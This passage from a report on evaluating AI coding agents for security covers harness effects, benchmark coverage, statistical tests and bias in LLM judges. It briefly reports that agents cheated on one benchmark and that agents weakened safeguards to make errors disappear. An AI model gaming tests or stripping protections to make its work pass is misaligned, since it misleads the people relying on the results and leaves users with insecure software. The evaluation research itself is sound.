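| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.9% | 5.6% | Claude Code | 44.1% | 9.5% |

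GPT-5.5 in Cursor had the highest joint score of all 21 pairs. In June, Endor Labs also tested Claude Fable 5, which reached 59.8% and 19.0% according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. The models' vendors have since released newer models.

GPT-5.5 completed many more tasks in Cursor than in Codex, but hardly any more of them securely. Claude Opus 4.8 produced almost the same amount of working code in Cursor, but six points more that was also secure. Gemini 3 Pro did better in Claude Code than in Cursor. No harness was best for every model, so a buyer can't use a standard correction to convert a model's score from one harness to another.

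Some caution is necessary with these figures. Endor Labs says the set has 200 tasks, which would make every score a multiple of 0.5%. Nearly all the published scores fit 179 tasks instead, so the company probably left some out of the scoring. *Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) explains that the company also had to correct some scores, partly because agents had cheated. The scores for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 also vary between versions of the test. The joint score was 10.5% in Zhao and colleagues' original results, 11.8% on their revised tasks and 7.8% when Endor Labs ran it.

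Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the models' effect from the harnesses' by comparing only tasks that all four models had completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most secure by this measure, at 30.4%, against 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 24 tasks in Claude Code, so the shared set there had at most 24 tasks, limited to those the weakest model could do.

The experiment by Deng and colleagues separates the effects of the model and the harness more cleanly, because they changed one thing at a time. With the standard harness and a mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the old vulnerability returned in 25.7% of runs. Adding security instructions to the harness reduced this to 11.9%. Switching instead to the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna raised it to 39.5%, while the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol did no better than Terra, at 26.2%. A buyer who compared only Terra and Sol would have missed the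 gain from changing the harness. However, the researchers recorded only whether the vulnerability returned, so a run that failed to build the feature could have counted as a success.

An organisation with many candidate models could first test them all on single functions in the same simple harness. It could then test the best few on repository tasks, running each in the agent that the organisation's developers would use with it. If a different model wins the second stage, running the finalists in a shared harness would help show whether the model or the agent is responsible.

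### Languages, weaknesses and flaws that span files

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Languages | CWE types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Completes a function | 119 | Five | 31 |
| Vul4J and VJBench | Repairs a vulnerability | 121, of which 46 usable in 2024 | Java | 37 |
| BaxBench | Builds a backend | 392 | Six | 13 |
| RealSec-bench | Writes a function for a project | 105 | Java | 19 |
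| SusVibes | Adds a feature as an agent | 186 | Python | 79 |

SusVibes uses Python, which manages memory automatically, so a company that writes C learns little from it about memory errors. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) fills part of this gap with 105 C and C++ tasks for agents, drawn from 41 open-source projects.

The number of CWE types can also be misleading. SusVibes covers 79 types with 186 tasks, an average of two to three per type, which is too few to tell whether a model handles a particular weakness well. RealSec-bench covers 19 types, but 56% of its tasks concern log injection, so its overall score mostly measures one weakness. An evaluator should list the weaknesses that would hurt the organisation most, then check that the benchmark has enough tasks for each.

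Different agents seem to have different strengths. In Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, 22 tasks had a secure solution from only one agent-model pair, while only four had working code from just one pair. Part of this difference may be chance, since secure solutions were rare and therefore less likely to overlap.

Some flaws can't appear in a single function. In a web application, one file may define which requests the server accepts, another may check who is logged in, and a third may fetch an invoice from the database. Even if the function that fetches the invoice is sound, the application is insecure if nothing checks that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it. Deng and colleagues found that faulty access control of this general kind was the largest category in live AI-built applications, accounting for 339 of 1,186 vulnerabilities and affecting 64% of the applications.

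One of their examples shows why the test must cover existing code as well as new code. An agent added a check for a valid key to a new group of requests but left 11 older request handlers without it. A test of the new feature would pass. To catch the problem, the evaluator would also have to send requests without a key to the old handlers.

RealSec-bench measures how far a flaw extends by counting the steps between the point where outside data enters and the point where it does harm. About 35% of its tasks have no intermediate step and 21% have more than three, with a maximum of 34. This count is useful for injection flaws but not for missing permission checks, where there may be no harmful data to follow. Backend and repository tasks can test for missing checks if someone writes an attack that logs in as the wrong user.

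If no public benchmark suits its software, an organisation can apply Zhao and colleagues' procedure to vulnerabilities it has fixed in its own code. The tasks would then be in the languages it uses and involve mistakes its developers have made.

### Should the prompt mention security?

Most of these benchmarks describe only the feature, because many users don't know which risks to mention. This tests whether the model notices the need for protection without being told. In TOSSS, asking for the more secure version raised the average score only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.777 on C and C++ and from 0.740 to 0.770 on Java. But Codestral 2508's score on C and C++ fell from 0.680 to 0.608.

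In the SusVibes results, the agents had already received a general reminder to consider security, although the feature requests do not mention security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger forms of help with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4. They either had the agent pick the relevant CWE types from a list before it began or told it which type the task was about.

| Help | Working | Working and secure |
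|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent picks the CWE types | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the CWE type | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the weakness for the agent added about six secure solutions out of 186, so the agent's main problem was not simply failing to think of the right category. It may not have known how the weakness would arise in that project, or it may have chosen a defence that the tests didn't accept.

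Wang and colleagues also got mixed results when they added general security guidelines to the prompts in RealSec-bench. The guidelines helped some models, but others wrote more code that failed to compile.

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the most effective prompt added that the code should be "ready for production", without mentioning security. With that addition, the vulnerability returned in 11.0% of runs, down from 25.7%. Asking the agent to review its own changes had almost no effect, at 23.8%. A more detailed, technical version of the request raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement. An evaluator who writes detailed specifications may therefore get worse security scores than one who writes short requests, even with the same model.

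The main run should use the kind of prompt the developers usually write, along with any standing instructions their agent receives. A second run that explicitly asks for secure code shows how much a policy of asking for security might help. Naming the exact weakness in the prompt helps to find out why a model fails, but it gives the model information that an ordinary user would have to discover.

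### How do the tasks compare with code in use?

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code. They identified these applications by looking for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a service that builds applications from a description. They then picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were online. Two agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited each of the 200. After removing duplicates and testing whether the flaws were exploitable, two of the researchers reviewed each remaining case by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, rated about two-thirds of them high or critical, and found at least one in 91% of the applications.

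In 658 cases, or 55%, the code broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned, such as checking input before using it. This was the most common cause, and CWEval, BaxBench and SusVibes all test for it. But another 260 vulnerabilities, or 22%, arose as the project changed or because nobody finished it properly. In 110 of them, a protection did not cover all the code that needed it. In 100, the agent weakened a safeguard to get rid of an error, and in 50, temporary code went live. A benchmark that makes one request and scores the result will miss most of these 260 vulnerabilities.

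*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to test longer exchanges. In almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, users interrupted or pushed back after about half of their prompts. None of the benchmarks above includes a user who changes the request or complains about an error halfway through.

Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep on the code before and after each commit, which is a saved set of changes. Where agents had written at least 99% of the lines, the commits introduced 0.47 new alerts per 1,000 added lines. The rate was 0.15 where people and agents had both contributed, and 0.12 where people had written all the code. This looks like strong evidence that agents write less secure code, but several things could distort it:

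- **One rule dominates.** A third of all the new alerts concern GitHub Actions, which run automatic jobs on a project. The rule objects when a project refers to someone else's job by a label that its owner can later move to different code. This is a real risk, but it says little about how an agent writes a login page.
- **The work differs.** Developers choose when to let an agent write everything. If they do so more often for new projects or configuration files, the type of work could explain part of the difference.
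- **The amount of code differs.** The overall rate was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If it covers the same commits, the agent-written ones contained at most about 6% of the added lines, although they came from 41% of the sessions. The other commits may therefore include large blocks of copied or generated code, which would lower their rate per line.
- **The developers are unusual.** All of them had chosen to publish their sessions through a tool called Entire, and about 16% of the sessions came from that tool's own repository.

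Semgrep's alerts are also not confirmed vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues found 0.41 exploitable vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in finished applications, while SWE-chat's figure of 0.47 counts new alerts in individual commits, so the two are not directly comparable.

Deng and colleagues' 91% can't show that AI made the software less secure, because they had no comparable group of applications written by people. They also studied only open-source web applications, and one of their auditing agents, Claude Code, had written many of them. However, two outside researchers who audited 20 of the applications found nothing the study had missed. To compare people and agents fairly, evaluators would give both the same features to build in the same projects and run the same attacks on the results.

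## How big must a difference between two models be to count?

Suppose two models each write one program per task for the same 121 tasks. Model A's programs pass every functional and security test on 66 tasks, and model B's on 55 (the numbers are invented). Model A leads by about nine percentage points, but the lead might shrink or disappear if the evaluator ran the models again or picked 121 other tasks of the same kind. Before paying more for model A, a buyer should know how easily chance could produce a lead this large.

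### Lucky answers and lucky tasks

Some of the luck in a model's score comes from variation in its answers. If a model writes a secure log function six times in ten, a test with one answer per task will record a pass on some runs and a failure on others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect for coding agents by running three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With the setup unchanged across ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in the same harness.

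A temperature of zero did not make the runs identical. Rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change a token, and one early difference can lead an agent to a different solution. Lowering the temperature can also change how well a model performs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores.

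The rest of the luck comes from which tasks are in the test. Someone could have written a different but equally reasonable version of CWEval, perhaps with fewer tasks on log injection. Repeated runs can't measure this variation, because every run uses the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that an evaluator can ignore it only when those particular tasks are all that matters. That might be true for a company that wants ten known vulnerabilities repaired, but not for one that wants to know how a model will handle next year's work.

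### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. With one answer per task, it covers both kinds of luck:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / T)

Here p is the pass rate and T is the number of tasks, not the temperature. The standard error is about 4.5 points for a pass rate of 50% on 121 tasks, and about 5 points for 73% on 80 independent tasks. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured score contains the true score in about 95% of tests. For a measured 50% on 121 tasks, that interval runs from 41% to 59%.

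The formula fails on very small tests. If a model passes all 20 tasks, the standard error is zero, but an exact calculation shows that the true pass rate could be as low as 83%. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer and colleagues warn that such approximations can mislead even with a few hundred tasks.

An evaluator who collects K answers per task can average them. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, then has two parts:

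variance = (variance between tasks + variance between answers / K) / T

Collecting more answers per task reduces only the error that comes from variation between answers to the same task. In an example from Miller, the tasks are spread evenly from those the model always fails to those it always passes. The variance in pass rates across tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same task is 1/6. On 121 tasks, the standard error would be 4.5 points with one answer per task, 2.9 with ten and 2.7 with a hundred, and it could never fall below 2.6. Using ten times as many tasks, with one answer each, would reduce it to 1.4.

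Treating 100 answers to each of 119 tasks as 11,900 independent results therefore understates the standard error. At a 50% pass rate, it would give about 0.5 points, when the correct figure in Miller's example is about 2.7.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If both models attempt the same tasks, neither can get ahead by drawing an easier set. The evaluator can then look at the tasks where the models differ. Here are two ways in which model A could pass 66 tasks and model B 55:

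| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 46 | 20 | 9 | 46 |
| Case 2 | 31 | 35 | 24 | 31 |

McNemar's test uses only the two middle columns. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of the tasks on which they differ. The test statistic is (wins − losses)² / (wins + losses), which is 121/29 = 4.17 in case 1 and 121/59 = 2.05 in case 2. The p-values are about 0.04 and 0.15. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

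The same 11-task lead is therefore significant in case 1 but not in case 2, where the models disagree more often and a lead of 11 is more likely to arise by chance. The 95% interval for model A's lead runs from 0.5 to 17.7 points in case 1 and from −3.2 to 21.4 in case 2. Someone who knew only the totals would have to treat the scores as unrelated and would get a p-value of about 0.16 in both cases.

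Even case 1 is borderline. An exact version of McNemar's test, which works like counting heads in 29 coin tosses, gives a p-value of 0.06 instead of 0.04. The evaluator should choose which version to use before seeing the results.

With several answers per task, the evaluator can subtract model B's pass rate from model A's on each task and calculate the standard error of these differences. Wang worked out how large a lead must be to reach significance on HumanEval's 164 tasks, for typical pairs of models with pass rates near 50%:

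| Method | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per task | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired scores, one answer per task | 8 points |
| Paired scores, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because the same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so most of the noise left after pairing comes from variation among a model's answers to the same task, which averaging reduces. However, Wang's data cover only tests of correctness. If two models have different security weaknesses, the tasks that are hard for one may less often be hard for the other, and pairing would then help less.

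### Tasks that belong together

Related tasks carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If a model always passed or failed all 14 versions of a BaxBench scenario together, the benchmark's 392 tasks would carry only as much information as 28 independent tasks. The standard error at a 50% pass rate would then be 9.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 392 tasks were independent. The actual standard error falls between these two values.

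Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the average score within each cluster before squaring them:

clustered standard error = √(Σ_c (Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄))²) / T

Here sᵢ is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score, the inner sum covers the tasks in cluster c, and the outer sum covers all clusters. If a model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a cluster together, their deviations from the average add up and the standard error grows. Miller calculated this clustered standard error for three tests of general ability and found it was 1.1 to 3.05 times as large as the ordinary standard error. For a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

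Generalised estimating equations (GEE) extend this idea to comparisons of several models. A GEE is a regression that estimates the average difference between models and calculates the uncertainty of that estimate from how much the results vary between clusters. The method allows results within a cluster to be correlated, and with enough clusters the standard errors stay valid even if the analyst assumes the wrong pattern of correlation.

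In their 32-model study, Santos de Moura and colleagues reduced each model's 100 answers on a task to one number, the functionality-security gap, and treated each task as a cluster. This avoids counting 11,900 answers as independent. But CWEval tests 15 of its 31 weaknesses in all five main languages, and a model that fails to clean log messages in Python will probably fail to do so in Go too. Clustering by task does not account for that connection, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger. An evaluator could check this by clustering by weakness, although 31 clusters are few for this method.

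### Comparing many models

Comparing four models means testing six pairs, and each test at the 0.05 level can give a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models 2,000 times and found a significant difference between at least one pair in 19% of the simulations.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so with six pairs a p-value must be below 0.0083 to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Mandujano Reyes also recommends a single test of whether the models differ at all before comparing pairs.

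Six older models scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 real exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it. One of those three had a p-value of 0.0034 under another defensible method, just above the corrected cutoff of 0.0033.

Santos de Moura and colleagues report 50 tests at the 0.05 level and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. They found 28 significant differences, far more than the two or three expected by chance, but only about ten would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Most of their broad pattern is therefore reliable, but a single result with a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence.

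An evaluator can reduce the problem by planning fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 tests, but a team that only wants to know whether any of nine candidates beats its current model needs nine.

### When to call a tie

If a comparison can't separate two models, the report should list them as tied. A numbered ranking would suggest a difference that the data don't support, and a buyer might pay more for the higher-ranked model because of it. A tie doesn't prove the models are equal. In case 2, model A could still be 21 points better.

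A test's size affects how often it produces ties. The table shows the smallest real difference that a paired comparison on 121 tasks would detect 80% of the time. The values are calculated with Miller's formula, assuming evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' true pass rates on each task.

| Answers per task | Smallest difference detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 points |
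| 10 | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,000 tasks with ten answers each. Miller calculates that 969 tasks would be enough if there were no variation between answers, but the calculation contains an arithmetic slip, and the stated assumptions give about 730.

Model A may also tie with B, and B with C, even though A is clearly better than C. Listing every model that the test can't distinguish from the leader avoids this problem and usually gives buyers what they need.

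In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined pairs of models with nearly tied scores on five benchmarks, rescoring the models on a subset of questions chosen to favour no model family. The overall order barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.900 to 0.948, where 1 means an identical order. But the order of nearly tied models could depend on which questions were included, so Zheng and Yang recommend extra evidence for any lead of less than one point.

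### Prompts and settings

None of these intervals accounts for the evaluator's own choices. In the prompt experiment by Rydén and colleagues, the choice of prompt changed performance by 9%. Repeating the same prompt only measures that prompt's effect more precisely.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of eight benchmarks, including HumanEval, with typos, extra spaces and paraphrases that left the tasks the same. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. The changes also affected newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But they ran each version only once, so ordinary variation in the models' answers may explain some of the changes in ranking.

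*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) tested 51 models, now outdated, on HumanEval coding problems that GPT-4 had reworded without changing their meaning. Models trained to follow instructions lost 3.4% of their score on average with longer descriptions and 4.0% with shorter ones, while models without that training improved slightly. A shift like this can change the order of models whose scores are close.

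Scores also shifted after small changes to the problems. GPT-4 and Claude 3 had tied on HumanEval at 82.3%. After GPT-4 altered one detail in each of 100 problems, Claude 3 solved 81 and GPT-4 solved 76. With only one answer per problem, a five-point lead could easily be luck, so evidence that a leaderboard is unstable needs the same statistical tests as the leaderboard.

The choice of harness can change a model's score far more than chance does. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one harness and 34.9% with the other. If a language model judges the code, the choice of judge adds uncertainty too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary 95% intervals ignore this uncertainty and become less reliable as the data grows. More data narrows the interval but doesn't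 correct a judge's consistent errors.

A practical remedy is to run every model with several prompts chosen in advance. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, used three for each kind of task: an established prompt and two paraphrases they checked by hand. The evaluator can then report each model's average score and range, and how well the rankings agree across prompts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures this agreement as the average rank correlation across all pairs of prompts. If the leader changes with the prompt, the leading models are tied for practical purposes unless the buyer knows which prompt its developers will use.

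Reporting only the best of several results inflates a model's score even when the model is no better. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% over ten identical runs in one harness, but its best run reached 37.0%. An evaluator who tries ten prompts and publishes only the highest score gives that model a similar advantage.

### What the report should state

A reader needs the following to judge whether a lead is real:

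- **Tasks:** how many the models actually attempted, and which are variants of each other. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.
- **Samples:** the number of answers or complete runs per task.
- **Intervals:** one for each score and one for each difference that the report discusses, with the method used for clusters.
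- **Pairing:** the tasks each model won and lost against the other, the number of comparisons and any correction.
- **Settings:** every prompt, temperature, output limit and harness that the evaluator tried, including those left out of the main results.

The evaluator should also publish the result for each task so readers can run paired tests themselves. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, clusters and multiple comparisons.

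For case 1, the entry might read: "Model A passed 66 of 121 tasks and model B passed 55, with one answer per task, one prompt and a temperature of 0.8. A passed 20 tasks that B failed, and B passed 9 that A failed. A's lead is 9.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 17.7, McNemar p = 0.04). This was one of three planned comparisons, so the cutoff for p is 0.017 and the models count as tied."

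## What does it take to treat every model equally in the test?

A paired test can show that model A's lead over model B is unlikely to be luck, but it can't show that the evaluator treated both models equally. If the prompt format suits only A, adding more tasks makes the estimate of A's lead more precise without removing the bias.

Equal treatment can mean giving every model the same prompt, sampling settings, output limit and extraction rule. It can also mean giving every model a format it can process properly and settings under which it works well, even if these differ between models. Most evaluations combine the two. Rydén and colleagues list "unified" techniques among their safeguards and use one extraction method for all models so as not to favour any. But they also give each model its own chat template, because some models would not have processed a single template properly.

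### Same settings or best settings?

Treating every model identically leaves the evaluator little room to favour one, and anyone checking the work has only one set of settings to read. It also suits an organisation that will keep the same prompt in its tools when it switches models.

A weakness of this approach is that the common settings may come from work on one of the candidates. Rydén and colleagues started their sampling experiment at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. *Code Llama* (2023), Meta's paper on one of the two model families in that experiment, reports pass@10 scores at the same values, which Meta's developers chose after their own tests. DeepSeek Coder still finished far ahead, so the settings didn't decide that comparison, but they could decide a closer one.

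Equal opportunity gives results closer to what a competent team would get, because the team would adapt its prompts to the model it had bought. In the prompt experiment described earlier, each model's best prompt was the other's worst, so the choice of a single shared prompt would have decided the winner. But under equal opportunity, an evaluator can always try one more prompt, and will probably try harder with a model they know well or expect to win.

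One solution is to give every model the same amount of tuning. The evaluator could try the same ten prompts with each model on 40 practice tasks, keep each model's best prompt, and then score it on different tasks so that picking the best of ten doesn't inflate the final score. If the evaluator also reports each model's score with a shared prompt, the buyer can see how much work a model needs. A model that goes from 40% to 55% with its own prompt may be a good choice only for a team that can maintain that prompt.

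### Where identical settings have unequal effects

**Chat templates.** Models need separate chat templates because the tags Llama 2 recognizes are stray characters to DeepSeek Coder. But LLMSecCode lets users write the template for a new model, and a mistake in it would lower only that model's score. An evaluator should compare each formatted prompt with the vendor's own example, and investigate if one model returns answers without code much more often than the rest.

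**Output limits.** Suppose one model reasons for 3,000 tokens before writing 200 tokens of code, while another writes the same code immediately. Under CWEval's original limit of 2,048 tokens, the first model is cut off before it writes any code and fails every task, while the second is unaffected. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for most of their models and 32,768 for two others. For four older models that don't reason before answering, they reused CWEval's own results, which were produced under the old limit.

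The comparison thus had three different token limits, which is fair if almost none of any model's answers reached its limit. A higher limit can let a model that reasons at length use up to 32 times as many tokens, at greater cost. That is a good reason to publish a second ranking in which every model gets the same amount of money per task, but not to cut off answers halfway through.

Santos de Moura and colleagues had to run GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.8, which could affect comparisons among OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ran at 0.8, so part of any difference between it and GPT-5 may come from the temperature, especially at k = 50, where more varied answers help. Running every model at 1 would have made the temperatures identical but the results harder to compare with earlier work on CWEval.

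Even at the same temperature, models differ in how random their output is. If one model gives its most likely next token a probability of 99% and another gives its own 60%, the second model's answers will vary more. An easy check is to rerun a few of the other models at temperature 1 and see how much their scores change.

**Numerical precision.** In the same study, Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each open-weight model in its vendor's quantised version, or at 16 bits if the vendor offered none. Most used 8 bits per number, and the three Kimi models used 4. The proprietary models ran at whatever precision their providers use. The researchers defend using quantised versions by citing research in which official ones did about as well as the originals on functional tests.

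This is reasonable in terms of equal opportunity, since a company running Kimi on its own hardware would probably download the same files. But functional tests can't show whether quantisation makes a model leave out security checks more often. An evaluator could find out by running the quantised and original versions of at least one open model on the same security tasks.

### A hidden difference in LLMSecCode's models

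Rydén and colleagues ran all nine models in 4-bit form for uniformity, although the smaller ones may not have needed it. The quantisation method, GPTQ, passes sample text through a model and chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible on that text. If the sample is code, the rounded model will tend to stay closest to the original on code.

The samples differed between models. The sample was coding instructions and answers for the six Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder models, and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the two Llama 2 models and Llama 3. Some settings also differed, including the length of the sample texts. So although all the models had 4 bits per number, the general-purpose ones may have lost more of their coding ability.

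Rounding errors from quantisation probably had a modest effect on the functional ranking. Llama 3 beat every version of Code Llama despite its Wikipedia sample, and models trained specifically on code would probably beat Llama 2 anyway. The effect on the security ranking is harder to guess. Llama 2 7B Chat came first in security, but the security tests could pass prose and broken code, so rounding errors that made Llama 2 worse at coding could also have made it look safer. Nobody has measured whether this happened. Rydén and colleagues could have tested it by running the 7-billion-parameter models unquantised, since these take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and their graphics card had 24.

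### How Rydén and colleagues tested impartiality

They answered their third research question with two requirements. R3, "Comparison", requires the framework's results to be similar to those of reliable outside evaluators. R4, "Comprehensiveness", requires the framework to evaluate several models on varied tasks, both synthetic and real, using measurable criteria.

They met R4 by running nine models on the generation, repair and security datasets described earlier. Using several datasets makes it less likely that one unusual dataset decides the ranking. But it can't correct a disadvantage that affects a model on every dataset, such as a poor template or a badly quantised copy. The range of models was also narrow, with six from Meta and three from DeepSeek.

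For R3, the researchers compared their Code Llama Instruct scores with HumanEval results published by the model's developers at Meta and CyberSecEval results published by Bhatt and colleagues, who also worked there.

| Model size | Test | Published | LLMSecCode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HumanEval | 34.8% | 37.8% | +3.0 |
| 13B | HumanEval | 42.7% | 43.9% | +1.2 |
| 34B | HumanEval | 48.2% | 48.2% | 0.0 |
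| 13B | CyberSecEval Instruct | 64.8% | 70.2% | +5.4 |
| 34B | CyberSecEval Instruct | 62.3% | 66.6% | +4.3 |

Rydén and colleagues summarise this as a 5% difference and conclude that their implementation is correct. However, the third row seems to use the wrong baseline. In *Code Llama*, the 34B Instruct model scores 41.5%, and the 48.2% appears to belong to the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. The real difference would then be 6.7 points, the largest in the table. The CyberSecEval rows are uncertain too, because the text of the LLMSecCode paper gives the differences as 7.0 and 5.3 points.

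None of the differences is negative, although Rydén and colleagues had expected their quantised models to do slightly worse. Besides the prose answers mentioned earlier, they suggest that the prompts, extraction method and sampling settings may have helped. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them, and the two evaluations agreed only roughly. Rydén and colleagues also didn't decide in advance how large a difference would count as a failure.

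The comparison with CyberSecEval doesn't fully apply to the run that produced their ranking, either, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for the comparison, as Bhatt and colleagues had, but used greedy decoding for the ranking.

### Why agreement doesn't establish impartiality

Matching published scores to within a few points is good evidence that the software works. If LLMSecCode had used the wrong template or failed to extract most of the code, Code Llama's HumanEval scores would probably have been much lower. Faithful reproduction of this kind is worth checking, but a ranking depends on the differences between models. If d is a model's score in the new evaluation minus its published score, then:

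new lead of A over B = published lead of A over B + (d_A − d_B)

The ranking stays the same if every model scores 5 points higher than before. But if model A's score rises by 3 points and model B's falls by 3, A gains 6 points on B, even though both models are within 5 points of their published scores.

The corrected Code Llama figures contain such a reversal. The 13B Instruct model leads the 34B one by 1.2 points in the developers' results but trails it by 4.3 in LLMSecCode. The original lead was only two tasks out of 164, so the models were practically tied. The evaluation passed R3 despite the reversal because Rydén and colleagues applied R3 to one model at a time.

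They also compared only one model family. Without the same figures for DeepSeek Coder, nobody can calculate d_A − d_B for Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder, the comparison where unequal treatment would have mattered most to a buyer.

Two evaluations can also share a bias. LLMSecCode reuses CyberSecEval's Instruct prompts, which a language model wrote, and the static analyser that selected the tasks and grades the answers. If the analyser has more rules for one model family's typical mistakes than for another's, both evaluations will be unfair to the first family, and their results will agree. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the second evaluator had chosen the tasks, prompts and oracles independently.

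R3 becomes a stronger check if the evaluator applies it to every model family and compares how far each deviates from its published scores. Vendors generally choose the formats and settings used to obtain those scores. If one family falls ten points short of its published scores while the others match theirs, the common settings may have put it at a disadvantage, or the vendor's figure may have been too generous, since vendors benefit from high scores. Reading some of the failed answers should help to distinguish these explanations, because formatting errors and unfinished programs point to a problem with the test rather than the model.

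### Do model judges favour their own family?

When a language model grades code, it may be grading its own answers or those of a closely related model. Favouritism is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing how several judges assessed the same answer.

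They had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The main measure was:

answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

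Counting how often a judge ranks its own answers above other models' answers would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, more than any other model, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, and it placed them only 0.97 places higher than they did. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the competing ones, but it still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

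Hiding the models' names does very little to reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Dropping the scoring criteria didn't help either, with a bias of 1.26 places. When they widened the comparison to both models from the same vendor, the bias was 1.27 places, but that average includes each model's assessment of itself, so it doesn't isolate how much models favour others from the same vendor.

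*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured bias toward related models separately from bias toward a judge's own answers, because no judge graded its own. Judges from four older open-weight families compared pairs of answers to 194 general prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The usual way to measure family bias is to subtract a judge's support for other families from its support for its own. Here that measure mostly reflected answer quality. It gave a bias of 16.0 percentage points for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and almost none for Yi, whose answers were the weakest. Comparing different judges' support for the same family instead gave a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

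Familiar wording may explain much of the family bias. Judges assigned, on average, about twice as much probability to each token in text from their own family as in other text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias. If it does, that would explain why hiding model names hardly helps, since the style of the answer remains.

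The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges favour their own model families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

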